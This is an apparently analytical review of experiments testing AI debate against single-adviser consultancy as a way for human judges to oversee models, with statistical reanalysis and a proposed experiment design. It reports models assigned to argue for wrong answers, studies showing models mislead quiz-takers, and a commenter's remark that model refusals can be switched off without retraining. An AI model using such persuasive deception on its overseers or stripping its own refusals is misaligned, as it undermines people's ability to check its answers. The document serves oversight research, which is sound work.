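The five judges had already worked on Khan and colleagues' story debates. In each pilot, each judge saw two debates and two consultancies, for a total of 10 of each. The first pilot used copies of GPT-4-Turbo as debaters and took its questions from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The second used Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, and much harder questions of the kind employers ask in job interviews.

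| | GPT-4 pilot, debate | GPT-4 pilot, consultancy | Claude pilot, debate | Claude pilot, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average confidence in the correct answer | 75.5% | 82% | 65.5% | 70% |
| Average number of turns | 5.5 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 8.1 |
| Average number of web searches | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Across the two pilots, judges were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies. With so few sessions, the difference could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.34 in a simple test).

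Both wrong verdicts in the GPT-4 debates were on the same question, possibly because its code looks almost exactly like the standard routine for writing a number in another base. The function takes the numbers 8 and 3, writes down the remainder when 8 is divided by 3, subtracts 3 from 8, and repeats until nothing is left. The numbers 8, 5 and 2 all leave a remainder of 2, so the output is 222. The standard routine divides by 3 at each step instead of subtracting it, and would give 22, the other option. A debater that did not trace each step could have mistaken the function for the standard routine and defended 22 in good faith, and a judge who could not program would have had trouble catching the error.

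### Dishonest advisers who fooled nobody

The group had planned to use consultancy both as a baseline and as a check on the experiment. If a single dishonest consultant can't fool the judge, the experiment can't show whether debate would protect the judge from being fooled.

The pilots failed this check badly. In the GPT-4 pilot, judges put an average of 84% on the correct answer when the consultant was honest and 80% when the consultant was dishonest. In the Claude pilot, the averages were about 66% and 87.5%, so judges were surer of the correct answer when the consultant argued against it. These averages imply that the GPT-4 pilot had five dishonest consultants and the Claude pilot only two, and that the single wrong verdict in consultancy followed a session with an honest consultant. The dishonest consultants therefore fooled no judges in seven sessions, but so few sessions are compatible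 with a true success rate of up to about 40%.

The arguments for wrong answers were often absurd. One question used a function that counts the sentences beginning with the word "I" in the text "Hello world". The correct answer was 0, but a consultant assigned to defend 1 appealed to the function's "broader, metaphorical analysis of sentence beginnings". A debater in the same pilot admitted that its answer was implausible. In the Claude pilot, a consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5 and then would not explain the claim.

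Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if its instructions contained any hint of misleading the judge, so the researchers had to remove them all. It still often refused or switched sides on easy questions, where it knew the answer. It refused less on harder questions, but the honest debater also made many more mistakes on them. The researchers tried giving each model a step-by-step record of the values in the program, with a doctored version for the model defending the wrong answer, but this helped only slightly. The experiment needed questions that were too hard for the judge, easy enough for the honest model, and suitable for a convincing lie, and very few questions met all three requirements with the models of early 2024.

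The group concluded that the setting was invalid and did not count the pilots as a negative result for debate. That is a fair reading, especially since the researchers had wanted low accuracy in consultancy from the start, though they set no threshold. The pilots also had no baseline for judges working unaided, a weakness that better liars would not have fixed. One judge reported solving the computation step by step without relying on the models, and nobody can tell how often the judges needed help.

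More recent models can mislead people, at least about general knowledge. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people to answer ten two-option quiz questions while chatting with a partner who argued for a right or a wrong answer. People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55.1%, compared with 62.4% when the partner was a person paid to persuade. In a follow-up with somewhat different questions, DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%. These results remove the simplest explanation for the code experiment's failure, that models could not mislead people. The experiment might still fail with newer models, because a quiz question does not require the model to keep up a false account of a program over eight rounds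 of questioning.

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* suggested using a model that had not been trained to be honest or harmless, or training an open model such as Llama 3 to argue for wrong answers. A commenter pointed out that there were already ways to switch off a model's refusals without retraining it. Another replied that willingness to lie would not be enough, because the model would also need to learn to debate well.

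### Why judges hardly searched the web

The search box was meant to serve the same purpose as verified quotations in debates about stories. A dishonest debater could in principle invent rules for the programming language and apply them consistently, and a judge who didn't program could expose this only by checking an outside source. The researchers therefore hoped that specific searches would decide debates, but judges searched about once or twice per session and opened less than one page on average. Some searched for the name of a single variable, a label made up by the programmer, because they couldn't tell it from a word of the programming language.

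One commenter was puzzled by this, asked how the group had chosen its judges, and doubted that they resembled the people who would judge debates between superintelligent systems. The commenter wrote that an obvious tactic would be to ask both models what to search for to verify their arguments, since even a persuasive model cannot change facts that people have already recorded elsewhere.

The suggestion is good, since the honest debater has every reason to name a useful search. But the judges' experience may have worked against it, because they had learned to judge in story debates, where software checked the quotations for them and there was nothing to look up. Judges may need training in using outside evidence, just as Khan and colleagues' judges needed training in reporting their confidence.

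### Ten scientific topics

Carro and colleagues chose ten unfamiliar topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers, images of black holes, embryo models grown without sperm or egg, and supersonic aircraft. For each topic, they wrote one true and one false broad statement, then ten pairs of narrower statements that fitted them.

The false broad statement about supersonic aircraft is that nobody has built one that flies reliably. In one of the narrower pairs, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false statement is that the country paid for exploratory research and then decided that supersonic passenger flight was not viable. Someone who has never heard of Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, will probably find the false statement more believable.

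Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of the debates, in three rounds with speeches of at most 100 words. Each debater had to argue in line with the broad statement on its side. In this example, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The dishonest debater had to deny that such an aircraft worked, and replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The debates included no verified quotations, and the researchers told judges not to look anything up, so judges could not check the dates or figures the debaters gave.

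The answer key is open to some doubt. The American government funded a supersonic airliner from the 1960s until Congress ended the funding in 1971, so the statement about research that the key marks false is less clearly false than it should be. The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources but acknowledge that no subject experts verified them.

The researchers recruited about 690 people through Prolific and kept 507. They removed people who failed an attention check or rushed, and in some conditions dropped others at random so that roughly half the judges held the true broad belief and half the false one. Each person judged one session. Before and after it, they chose between the two narrower statements and rated their confidence.

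The study had five conditions. In the consultancy condition, the judge exchanged messages with a single adviser, also played by Claude Opus 4.5. In the other four, the judge read a finished debate, then answered the same question again, answered a related question, or answered the same question before and after a group discussion with either other people or two AI models.

### From 41% to 58%

Carro and colleagues' main result is that debate raised judge accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Of the 92 judges in this condition, 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way.

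The test behind the p-value counts only the 23 judges who changed their minds. If the debates had carried no information about the truth, switches in each direction would have been equally likely, as with 23 coin tosses. Nineteen or more tosses would land on the same side only about 0.3% of the time, so the debates clearly pushed judges towards the truth more often than away from it. The published p-value is higher because the researchers corrected it for the many tests they ran.

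That result leaves out the 69 judges who did not change their answers, of whom 34 were right and 35 wrong. Among all 92 judges, 53 were right at the end (58%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 68%). The interval includes 50%, so this condition alone cannot rule out that people who read such a debate do no better than chance (p is roughly 0.18). The judges started below 50%, and more than half of their 16-point gain only brought them up to chance.

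Judges who held the false broad belief started low largely because the researchers wrote the false statements to appeal to people with that belief. Only 9 of these 45 judges were right at first, compared with 29 of the 47 who held the true belief. After the debate, 20 of the first group (44%) and 33 of the second (70%) were right, gains of 24 and 9 points. The two groups corrected their mistakes at almost the same rate, 13 out of 36 and 6 out of 18, so the group with the false belief gained more because it had more mistakes to correct.

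The two conditions with group discussion provide better evidence because their judges first read the same kind of debate alone and answered before talking to anyone. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of judges.

| What the judge had just read or done | Judges | Right before | Right after | Moved to the truth | Moved away from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, with no discussion to follow | 92 | 38 | 53 | 19 | 4 |
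| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 66 | 80 | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with models | 105 | 53 | 57 | 18 | 14 |
| All three groups of debate judges | 324 | 157 | 190 | 58 | 25 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 | 39 | 16 | 18 |

The headline result in the abstract comes from the group with the largest gain, 16 points. The other two groups gained 11 and 4. Across all three groups, the 324 judges' accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 points, and the 95% range for their final accuracy is about 53% to 64%. This effect is smaller than the one in the abstract but better supported, because the whole range is above both chance and the judges' starting accuracy. The judges were still wrong about four times in ten after reading a debate between two copies of a very capable model.

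### Debate against consultancy

Consultancy did not help judges, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The consultants also did harm, unlike those in the code pilots, as 18 of the 41 judges who started with the right answer gave it up. Dishonest consultants could evidently fool people in this setting, which makes it a fairer test of debate.

Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy with human judges, and a significant gain in only one condition does not establish that the two differ. After the session, accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, a difference of 9 points with a 95% range from 6 points worse to 24 points better for debate. The consultancy group also had a head start, since 48 of its 80 judges already held the true broad belief. Giving equal weight to judges who started with true and false beliefs widens the difference to 11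 points, which could still be due to chance.

Debate looks better if you compare the changes, a rise of 16.3 points with debate and a fall of 2.5 with consultancy. The difference is barely significant in a simple test (p ≈ 0.03, uncorrected for multiple tests). When all 324 debate judges are included, it shrinks to 13 points and p rises to about 0.10. Debate was probably the better format, but the consultancy condition had only 80 people, too few to be sure.

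The evidence is much stronger on how the two formats differ.

| Format | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all 324 judges | 25 of 157 (16%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |
| Consultancy, 80 judges | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Judges who started with the right answer were far more likely to keep it after a debate than after a consultancy with a single adviser, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Judges who started with the wrong answer corrected it no more often after a debate than after a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern with COVID-19 claims. The new paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, accurately describes what happened in the debates, but debate's advantage over consultancy was in helping judges keep right answers.

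Judges could question the consultant but could only read the debates, which makes the two formats harder to compare. If questioning helps judges, consultancy had an advantage, so the result is stronger evidence for debate. But a live conversation may also be more persuasive than text, and that would help a dishonest consultant as much as an honest one.

Consultancy also made judges more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, compared with 58% to 68% in the debate condition with no discussion. Confidence after a debate was somewhat useful for predicting accuracy. In the debate and discussion conditions, 75% of verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right, compared with 61% of all verdicts, but only 28% of verdicts reached that level of confidence. Confident verdicts were far more reliable in Khan and colleagues' story debates.

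Judges who were less sure before the debate gained about four points more than the others, but this could be chance.

### Answering a related question

A judge may learn from a debate which side to pick without learning about the subject. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate about one question and then answer another on the same topic. After the debate about American policy in the 1970s, for instance, a judge might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight that showed such aircraft could not work. A judge who had become convinced that Concorde flew commercially should choose the commercial flight.

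Accuracy was 50.6% on the original question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question after it. The eight-point difference may partly reflect how hard each question was, so the researchers tested the final figure against chance. Its 95% range is 49% to 67%, and the p-value after correction is 1.0.

They nevertheless suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because final accuracy was almost the same as when judges answered the original question again. The difference was less than a point, but its 95% range extends from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is also consistent with the benefit largely disappearing on the new question.

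The idea is still plausible, because the rules obliged each debater to argue from a broad statement, so a debate about one question covered much that was relevant to the others. Judges who began with the false broad belief scored 31% before the debate and 48% on the related question. Those who began with the true belief scored 73% and 71%. These differences are too uncertain to rely on, but they are in the direction we would expect if some judges had changed their view of the topic. Such differences would be less likely in a debate where the speakers kept to the narrow question.

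### Discussion and voting

A supervisor could use several judges instead of one. The judges could discuss the debate together or vote without talking.

In the discussion condition, two to four people each read a debate and answered alone, then met in an online chat room. One of the researchers ran the chat, using neutral prompts to encourage everyone to take part, and ended it after three to ten minutes. The debate had raised these judges' accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%. Discussion raised their average confidence from 66% to 71% but did not improve their accuracy, which was 62.2% afterward.

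Discussion with AI models went only slightly better. Each participant joined a chat with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which each argued for one of the two statements. The researchers did not tell participants who or what the other speakers were. Accuracy rose from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1% after the discussion, a net change of three people out of 105. The models repeated the two sides of a debate that participants had already read, so there was little reason to expect a larger gain.

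Voting produced the highest accuracy. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues formed 72 hypothetical groups of three judges who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted before and after it. Under simple majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. In confidence-weighted voting, each vote counts in proportion to the judge's stated confidence, so one judge who is 90% confident outweighs two who are 40% and 30% confident. Under this rule, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both rules). The weighted vote got 47 groups right and the simple majority 45, too small a difference to favour either.

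The gain from voting is about what arithmetic predicts. If each judge is right with probability p, and the judges make their mistakes independently, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

This gives 63% at p = 0.586, the accuracy of all 324 judges after a debate. Voting therefore seems to have increased the small lead over chance that the debates had given the judges. When individual accuracy is below 50%, a majority is wrong more often than its members. Groups in which most people had started with the false broad belief were right only 19% of the time before the debate under either rule, and 42% or 44% after it. The 95% range for the best figure, 65.3%, is about 54% to 75%. The votes come from the same people as the individual results, so they are not separate confirmation that debate works.

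Pooled verdicts were far more accurate in Khan and colleagues' trial, where individual judges were more accurate and each had read a different transcript. In the science experiment, all three judges in a group had read the same debate, so a bad argument could mislead them all, and no method of combining their votes would correct the error.

### Model judges on the same debates

Results with model judges were mixed. Without an assigned starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Small models also tended to favour whichever argument came first. When models were instructed to hold a true or false broad belief, debate helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 7 and 10 points but barely changed the overall accuracy of Claude Sonnet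 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. Panels of seven models did no better than panels of three, and making three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 agree on an answer lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion helped only when a panel mixed different models and personas. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the stronger models probably knew many of these facts already. Most of them were far more accurate than the human judges both before and after debate, even though they gained less from it. The judge's ability also matters. In tests on code, logic and mathematics, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, found that debate beat consultancy only if the weaker model judging it was above a certain level of capability.

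## Which differences in design explain the disagreement

The table compares the experiments with human judges. The last column gives judge accuracy with debate minus accuracy under the comparison, in percentage points.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | What judges could see besides the arguments | Rounds | Judge's questions | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Freelance writers | 194 crowd workers | Quotations, and the story for 90 seconds | 1 | No | Same material without arguments | −1.6 to −4.6, depending on the wrong option |
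| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Freelance writers | 16 selected freelancers | Quotations, and the story for five minutes | 2 | No | Same material without arguments | −2.6 or −2.0, depending on payment |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Student debaters and researchers | The same group | Quotations | Open-ended | Yes | Consultancy | +10 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | GPT-4 | The same group | Quotations | Open-ended | Yes | Consultancy | −2 |
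| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 21 trained annotators | Quotations | 3 | In half the formats | Consultancy; unaided | +10; +28 |
| New York University code pilots | GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus | 5 non-programmers | The code and the web | Open-ended | Yes | Consultancy | −15, from 20 sessions each |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 | GPT-4o | 68 people with strong views | Cited evidence | 3 | Yes | Consultancy; own first answer | +10; +7 |
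| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 92 laypeople in the main condition | Nothing | 3 | No | Consultancy; own first answer | +9; +16 |

### Three reasons for the 2023 success

Michael and colleagues gave three reasons why their 2023 debates might have helped judges when the 2022 debates had not. One was that their debates had no fixed length. The judge could always ask for another round, so a debater who lied always risked exposure, whereas in 2022 nobody had to defend an argument against more than one reply. The researchers thought this risk might have discouraged lying and given judges more reason to trust what the debaters wrote.

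They also credited the judge's questions, which let debaters clear up the judge's confusion. Their last reason was a wider expertise gap. The 2023 judges had to rely on the debate, whereas the 2022 judges could search the story themselves and may have learned so much by skimming that they paid little attention to the arguments.

These features all changed at once, along with the debaters, the judges and the selection of questions, so the 2023 experiment cannot show which change mattered. Michael and colleagues warn that its accuracy figures are not comparable with those from 2022.

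### Length and questions from the judge

Later trials give little support to the idea that debates need open-ended length. Khan and colleagues fixed their debates at three rounds, and people still judged them with 88% accuracy. The risk of exposure in a later round is unlikely to have kept those debaters honest. The models did not learn from one debate to the next, and the procedure that chose their arguments tested each one against a dummy opponent who only insisted on being right. That test would not have penalized a false claim that a real opponent could easily refute in the next round.

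The 2023 debates were also short, averaging 2.7 rounds. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds because debaters needed at least that many to attack each other's case and then defend their own. When they tried up to six rounds with model judges, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round. Seven of the 16 human judges they surveyed would have liked more than three rounds, but nobody has tested whether more rounds would make people more accurate.

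Some chance to reply probably matters, since a quarter of the failed 2023 debates ended right after the opening statements. But in the second 2022 experiment, one round of replies was not enough to make the arguments useful.

Most of the evidence for letting judges ask questions comes from the autumn 2022 pilots for the 2023 experiment, in which debates without questions confused both judges and debaters. Michael and colleagues published no accuracy figures for those pilots. Khan and colleagues tested judges' questions directly and found no benefit, although their judges could intervene only twice. Judges in the COVID-19 debates could ask questions and gained 7 points over their first answers, while judges in the science debates could only read and gained 10 points across all three groups. The topics differ too much for a close comparison, but debate can clearly improve judges' answers even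 when they can't ask questions.

### Hidden text

The hidden text is therefore the strongest remaining explanation. GPT-4's debates in 2023 were clumsy and repetitive, yet they raised judges' accuracy from close to 50% to 78%. Khan and colleagues offer much the same explanation as Michael and colleagues, that judges have to use the debate when they lack the source but may disregard it when they can work on the question alone.

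Their tests with model judges fit this explanation. On nine of ten standard benchmarks with no hidden information, GPT-4 was less accurate when it judged a debate between copies of itself than when it answered alone. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

The evidence from people is less clear, because Michael and colleagues both hid the story and removed the time limit. The judges in the 2022 experiments may have neglected the arguments because they were in a hurry. Haste is a weaker explanation for the second of those experiments, which allowed five minutes per judgement. In its untimed pilot, the judges the researchers later selected typically spent 73 seconds on the first arguments and quotations and 117 seconds on the story.

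Debate can improve on a judge's first answer even when no text is hidden, as it did in the study by Carro and colleagues. Hiding text seems to go with larger gains, but this is partly because judges then start out knowing so little. Someone who knows nothing about a story can learn a lot from almost any accurate information about it.

The comparisons with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, are more informative. Debate led by 10 points in the hidden-story experiments, both with human debaters and with GPT-4-Turbo. It also led by 10 points on COVID-19 claims and by 9 on unfamiliar science. The science figure is too uncertain to tell us much, and debate's lead on climate claims was apparently smaller. Still, if debate needed a hidden text to work, its lead should have been clearly larger in the story experiments.

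Hidden text may therefore explain how much judges learn from a debate, but not why they do better with two advisers than with one. It could still explain the 2022 results, because those experiments never compared two advisers with one.

### A different baseline

Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the quotations. Later researchers compared debate with a single adviser, with no help, or with the judge's own first answer. In all of those comparisons, adding the debate also changed the evidence the judge saw.

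By the later standard, the first 2022 experiment was a small success for debate, since its judges did better with quotations and arguments than with the story alone. Parrish and colleagues might have found a larger gain if they had compared debate with consultancy, because a writer who defended a wrong answer with well-chosen quotations and no opponent could probably have misled some hurried judges. Debate might then have beaten consultancy with the same arguments that failed to improve on quotations alone. Part of the disagreement between 2022 and 2023 may therefore come from what the researchers compared debate with.

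Consultancy also has a weakness as a baseline, because it differs from debate in two ways. The judge hears no rebuttal and sees only the evidence that one side has chosen. When judges are more accurate with debate, either difference could be the reason.

### The missing test of quotations alone

To separate the effect of the quotations from the effect of the arguments, an experiment needs judges who see both sides' quotations but none of their arguments, and who cannot read the source. No later human trial included this condition. Michael and colleagues ran four conditions with people, Rahman and colleagues two, and Carro and colleagues five. Khan and colleagues list ten human experiments, which varied the models, instructions, length of arguments and other details. One of these showed judges only the question and options, but none showed them quotations without arguments. The code pilots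 had only debate and consultancy.

The pilot for the second 2022 experiment came closest to providing the missing comparison. Parrish and colleagues report that 32 judges first answered with no time limit and no access to the story, seeing either quotations alone or quotations with arguments. The researchers used the pilot to set time limits and select judges, and their paper reports how long these answers took but not how many were right.

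The arguments did not help judges in any published test that held the quotations constant or removed only the arguments. The two 2022 experiments found this with human judges. Khan and colleagues found it with a model judge, which did better with quotations alone in both debate and consultancy. Many judges in the 2022 pilot also said they relied on the quotations, mainly to rule out an answer.

However, more quotation does not necessarily lead to better judgement. Multiplying the averages that Michael and colleagues report gives the approximate amount of new quotation in each condition.

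| Condition | New quotation per session, in characters | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 debate | 480 | 78% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 710 | 80% |
| Human debate | 980 | 84% |
| Human consultancy | 1,600 | 74% |

Judges saw the most quoted text in human consultancy and were least accurate there. If quotations were the main thing that helped judges in the human debates, they must have helped because opposing sides chose them. The data fit that explanation as well as the one Michael and colleagues prefer, in which unrefuted claims gain credibility.

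One test would be to remove the arguments from the 2023 debates and show new judges only the quoted passages. If the judges still reached 84% accuracy, debate would be a good way to collect balanced evidence, but two people could do the same job with less work by highlighting passages for each side. If the judges reached only 65%, the arguments would account for 19 points of accuracy.

If debate helped on the story questions because judges could see verified quotations, that would be little evidence that it helps with tasks where there may be no source to quote, such as when a supervisor might want help judging a plan or a long chain of reasoning. The science debates had no verified quotations and still helped, which is mildly encouraging. But those debaters also told judges facts the judges did not know, such as when Concorde began carrying passengers, so that experiment also cannot show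 whether the arguments or the new information helped.

### Judges, pay, debaters and questions

Better judges probably don't explain the later successes. Parrish and colleagues had already chosen their judges carefully, favouring teachers, writers and lawyers, and for the second 2022 experiment they kept only the more accurate half. Arguments still did not help. Rahman and colleagues recruited members of the public, as did Carro and colleagues, and in both studies debate improved on the judges' first answers.

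Training and feedback do not explain the pattern either. In the first 2022 experiment, workers learned after each task whether they had been right, and they improved by about four points with practice, with or without seeing arguments. Khan and colleagues' judges received no such feedback during the main trial, yet they reached the highest accuracy.

Pay is a more plausible explanation for the result of the first 2022 experiment. Parrish and colleagues paid workers 15 cents per task and another 40 cents for a correct answer. Workers who were right 70% of the time therefore averaged 43 cents per task, and those who were right 80% of the time averaged 47 cents. If a task took 90 seconds, spending nine more seconds on the arguments would have lowered a worker's hourly earnings even if it raised their accuracy from 70% to 80%. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues paid by the hour, so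 their judges didn't earn less by reading carefully. However, the judges in the second 2022 experiment lost money for wrong answers, and arguments did not help them either.

The 2022 debaters were not obviously poor. Parrish and colleagues chose the 14 writers for the first experiment from 112 applicants, and members of the team later rated the arguments highly. Skill probably explains some of the differences among the later story experiments, since people were less accurate when weaker models debated. But even with weak debaters, judges did far better than chance when the story was hidden.

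The experiments also used different kinds of questions. Raters in the second 2022 experiment suspected that the format was especially difficult for questions of interpretation, where both answers are defensible. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every careful reader had called unambiguous, which must have helped. Michael and colleagues were less strict, and their debaters rated the official answer as completely arguable 10% of the time and as probably or definitely wrong another 3%, but debate still beat consultancy.

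The later questions should have been harder in one respect, because both later story experiments used the wrong option that careful readers had found most tempting. In the first 2022 experiment, adding arguments lowered accuracy by 4.6 points when the wrong option qualified only because careful readers had chosen it as the best distractor, and by 1.6 to 2.8 points for other wrong options. That difference may be chance, but it gives no reason to think that easier wrong answers produced the later successes.

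### Which results conflict

The 2022 and 2023 results can both be right. Arguments may add nothing for people who have the quotations and can search the story, while two advisers help more than one when people can't see the story at all. The science result does not contradict the 2022 results, because the science judges had no evidence before the debate. The code pilots don't conflict with the other results, since their dishonest consultants fooled nobody.

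The clearest conflict is between two studies in which people judged GPT-4 models arguing about stories the judges could not read. Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debate over consultancy, while Khan and colleagues found a significant one. The obvious explanation is that Khan and colleagues had better debaters, which used a newer model and the best of 16 versions of each argument.

The first trial run that Khan and colleagues describe, from November 2023, counts against that explanation. It used the same long-context version of GPT-4 as the 2023 experiment, with no selection among versions. Judges still did better with debate than with consultancy, and they were at least 86% accurate in static debates.

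Differences in the instructions, judges, questions and transcript lengths could all have contributed. In that early run, debate transcripts were longer than consultancy transcripts. In a later run, the researchers gave consultants twice as many words as each debater to check whether length alone explained debate's advantage, and debate still won.

The results may also conflict less than they seem to. The 2023 experiment had only 87 GPT-4 debates and 76 consultancies, so its result is compatible with debate being anywhere from about 15 points worse than consultancy to about 10 points better.

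Researchers also disagree about the value of judges' questions, but they have tested different amounts of questioning.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would start from one standard debate and change one feature at a time. It would use the same questions throughout, assign judges to conditions at random, and pay them by the hour with no time limit. The standard debate could have three rounds about a story the judge cannot read, with verified quotations and no questions from the judge.

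| Condition | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Both sides' quotations, without arguments | Whether arguments add anything to the evidence |
| Quotations chosen by someone with no side to defend | Whether opponents choose more useful evidence, when compared with the condition above |
| Standard debate, with the story open to the judge | Whether hiding the text matters |
| Quotations without arguments, with the story open | Whether arguments help more when the text is hidden |
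| Standard debate, with unlimited questions after each round | Whether the judge's questions help |
| Standard debate, but the debaters do not know which round is last | Whether the risk of another reply improves the arguments |
| One adviser, with twice as many words per round | How debate compares with consultancy |

The most important comparison is among four of these versions, with the story hidden or open, each with and without arguments. If arguments add ten points when the story is hidden and nothing when it is open, then judges' access to the story explains why the 2022 arguments failed. If arguments add nothing in either case, the later successes in story debates probably came from the quotations.

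Reliably detecting such a ten-point difference would require roughly 550 independent judgements in each of the four conditions, or about 2,200 in total, and more if the same people judged many questions. That is feasible, since Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements over their whole project.

It would be easier to start by reusing the 2023 debates. The judges' screen listed the quotations in a separate panel, in the order they appeared in the story, and researchers could show new judges that panel alone. This test might underestimate how much quotations can help judges, because debaters chose them to accompany an argument and some would make little sense without it. A fairer test would need new debates in which both sides knew from the start that the judge would see only their quotations.

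## Why results from human judges are noisy

Carro and colleagues in effect ran the same debate experiment three times, and judge accuracy rose by 16 points in one group, 11 in another and 4 in the third. If the true gain were the same in all three groups, chance would still produce gains this far apart about a quarter of the time (a rough test gives p ≈ 0.23), so the gap between 16 and 4 points is weak evidence that the groups differed.

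Results from human judges vary for three reasons. With few judgements, the result depends heavily on which questions and transcripts happen to come up. Judges differ in skill, so the result also depends on who takes part. And the same judge might decide the same debate differently on another day. Collecting more judgements from the same people averages out this inconsistency, but averaging out the differences in skill requires more people.

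### How many judgements a comparison needs

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will give a significant result when a real difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose judges are right with probability p₁ in one format and p₂ in another. The number of independent judgements needed in each format is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

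The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from 80% power. n is about 256 for accuracies of 84% and 74%, as in the human debates and consultancies of 2023. It is about 1,090 for 80% and 75%, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed.

Michael and colleagues had 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies. If debate's true advantage was ten percentage points, an experiment of that size had about a 46% chance of detecting it. At two hours of people's combined time per debate, 256 debates would have taken more than 500 hours, not counting consultancies.

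The table applies the same calculation to the main experiments. The third column gives the difference that each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting if its judgements were independent.

| Comparison | Judgements in each condition | Detectable difference, in points | Observed difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round, with and without arguments | about 4,400 and 4,400 | 3 | about −2 to −3 |
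| Michael and colleagues, human debate and consultancy | 154 and 96 | 15 | +10 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debate and consultancy | 87 and 76 | 18 | −2 |
| Khan and colleagues, debate and consultancy | about 480 and 480 | 7 | +10 |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate and consultancy on COVID-19 | 448 and 448 | 9 | +10 |
| Carro and colleagues, debate and consultancy | 92 and 80 | 21 | +9 |

Low power also tends to exaggerate the effects that reach significance. In the 2023 experiment, with 154 debates and 96 consultancies, a difference had to be about ten points to be significant at the 5% level. If debate's true advantage was seven points, the result could have been significant only if chance raised the measured advantage by about three more. The ten-point advantage it found is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, although later experiments with more judgements found much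 the same advantage.

Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that 200 participants would be enough to detect a "medium" effect on a standard scale. When judges are right about half the time, a medium effect is a difference of about 25 percentage points between groups. Detecting a ten-point difference at that accuracy takes about 390 people in each group.

### Recomputing the 2023 result

The published percentages imply that judges were right in 130 of the 154 human debates and 71 of the 96 human consultancies. A simple test of two proportions divides the difference between them by its standard error under the assumption that both formats are equally good:

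z = (0.844 − 0.740) / √[0.804 × 0.196 × (1/154 + 1/96)] ≈ 2.03.

Here 0.804 is the accuracy over all 250 sessions. This gives p ≈ 0.043, which rounds to the reported 0.04. Some statistical software also applies a continuity correction, because counts change only in whole steps, and this raises p to about 0.063. Both versions are standard, and the corrected one is more conservative.

The uncorrected result also depends on a single verdict, because p would have been about 0.059 if one more debate judge had been wrong. The result is therefore moderate evidence for debate, whether p is just above or just below 0.05.

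### Judgements that are not independent

All of these calculations assume that each judgement is independent of the others. But a careless judge is careless in many debates, so we learn less about people in general from ten verdicts by one judge than from one verdict by each of ten judges.

Judgements about the same story can also be correlated. For each story in the 2023 experiment, two or three participants usually read the text and debated the questions, while the others judged. If a debater had misunderstood the plot, several judges would have heard a poor case for the right answer. The researchers also ran more than one debate on some questions.

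Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of judgements per judge and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same judge. Dividing the number of judgements by the design effect gives the number of independent judgements they are worth. When ρ is 0, nothing is lost. When ρ is 1, a judge's later verdicts add nothing to the first.

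Even a correlation between judgements that is too small to notice in any one judge can remove half or more of the information in a trial. In the main trial run by Khan and colleagues, 21 judges gave about 45 judgements each, for a total of 953. If the correlation between judgements by the same judge (ρ) is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 44 × 0.02 = 1.88, and the 953 judgements carry as much information as about 507 independent ones. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 3.2, and they carry as much information as about 300.

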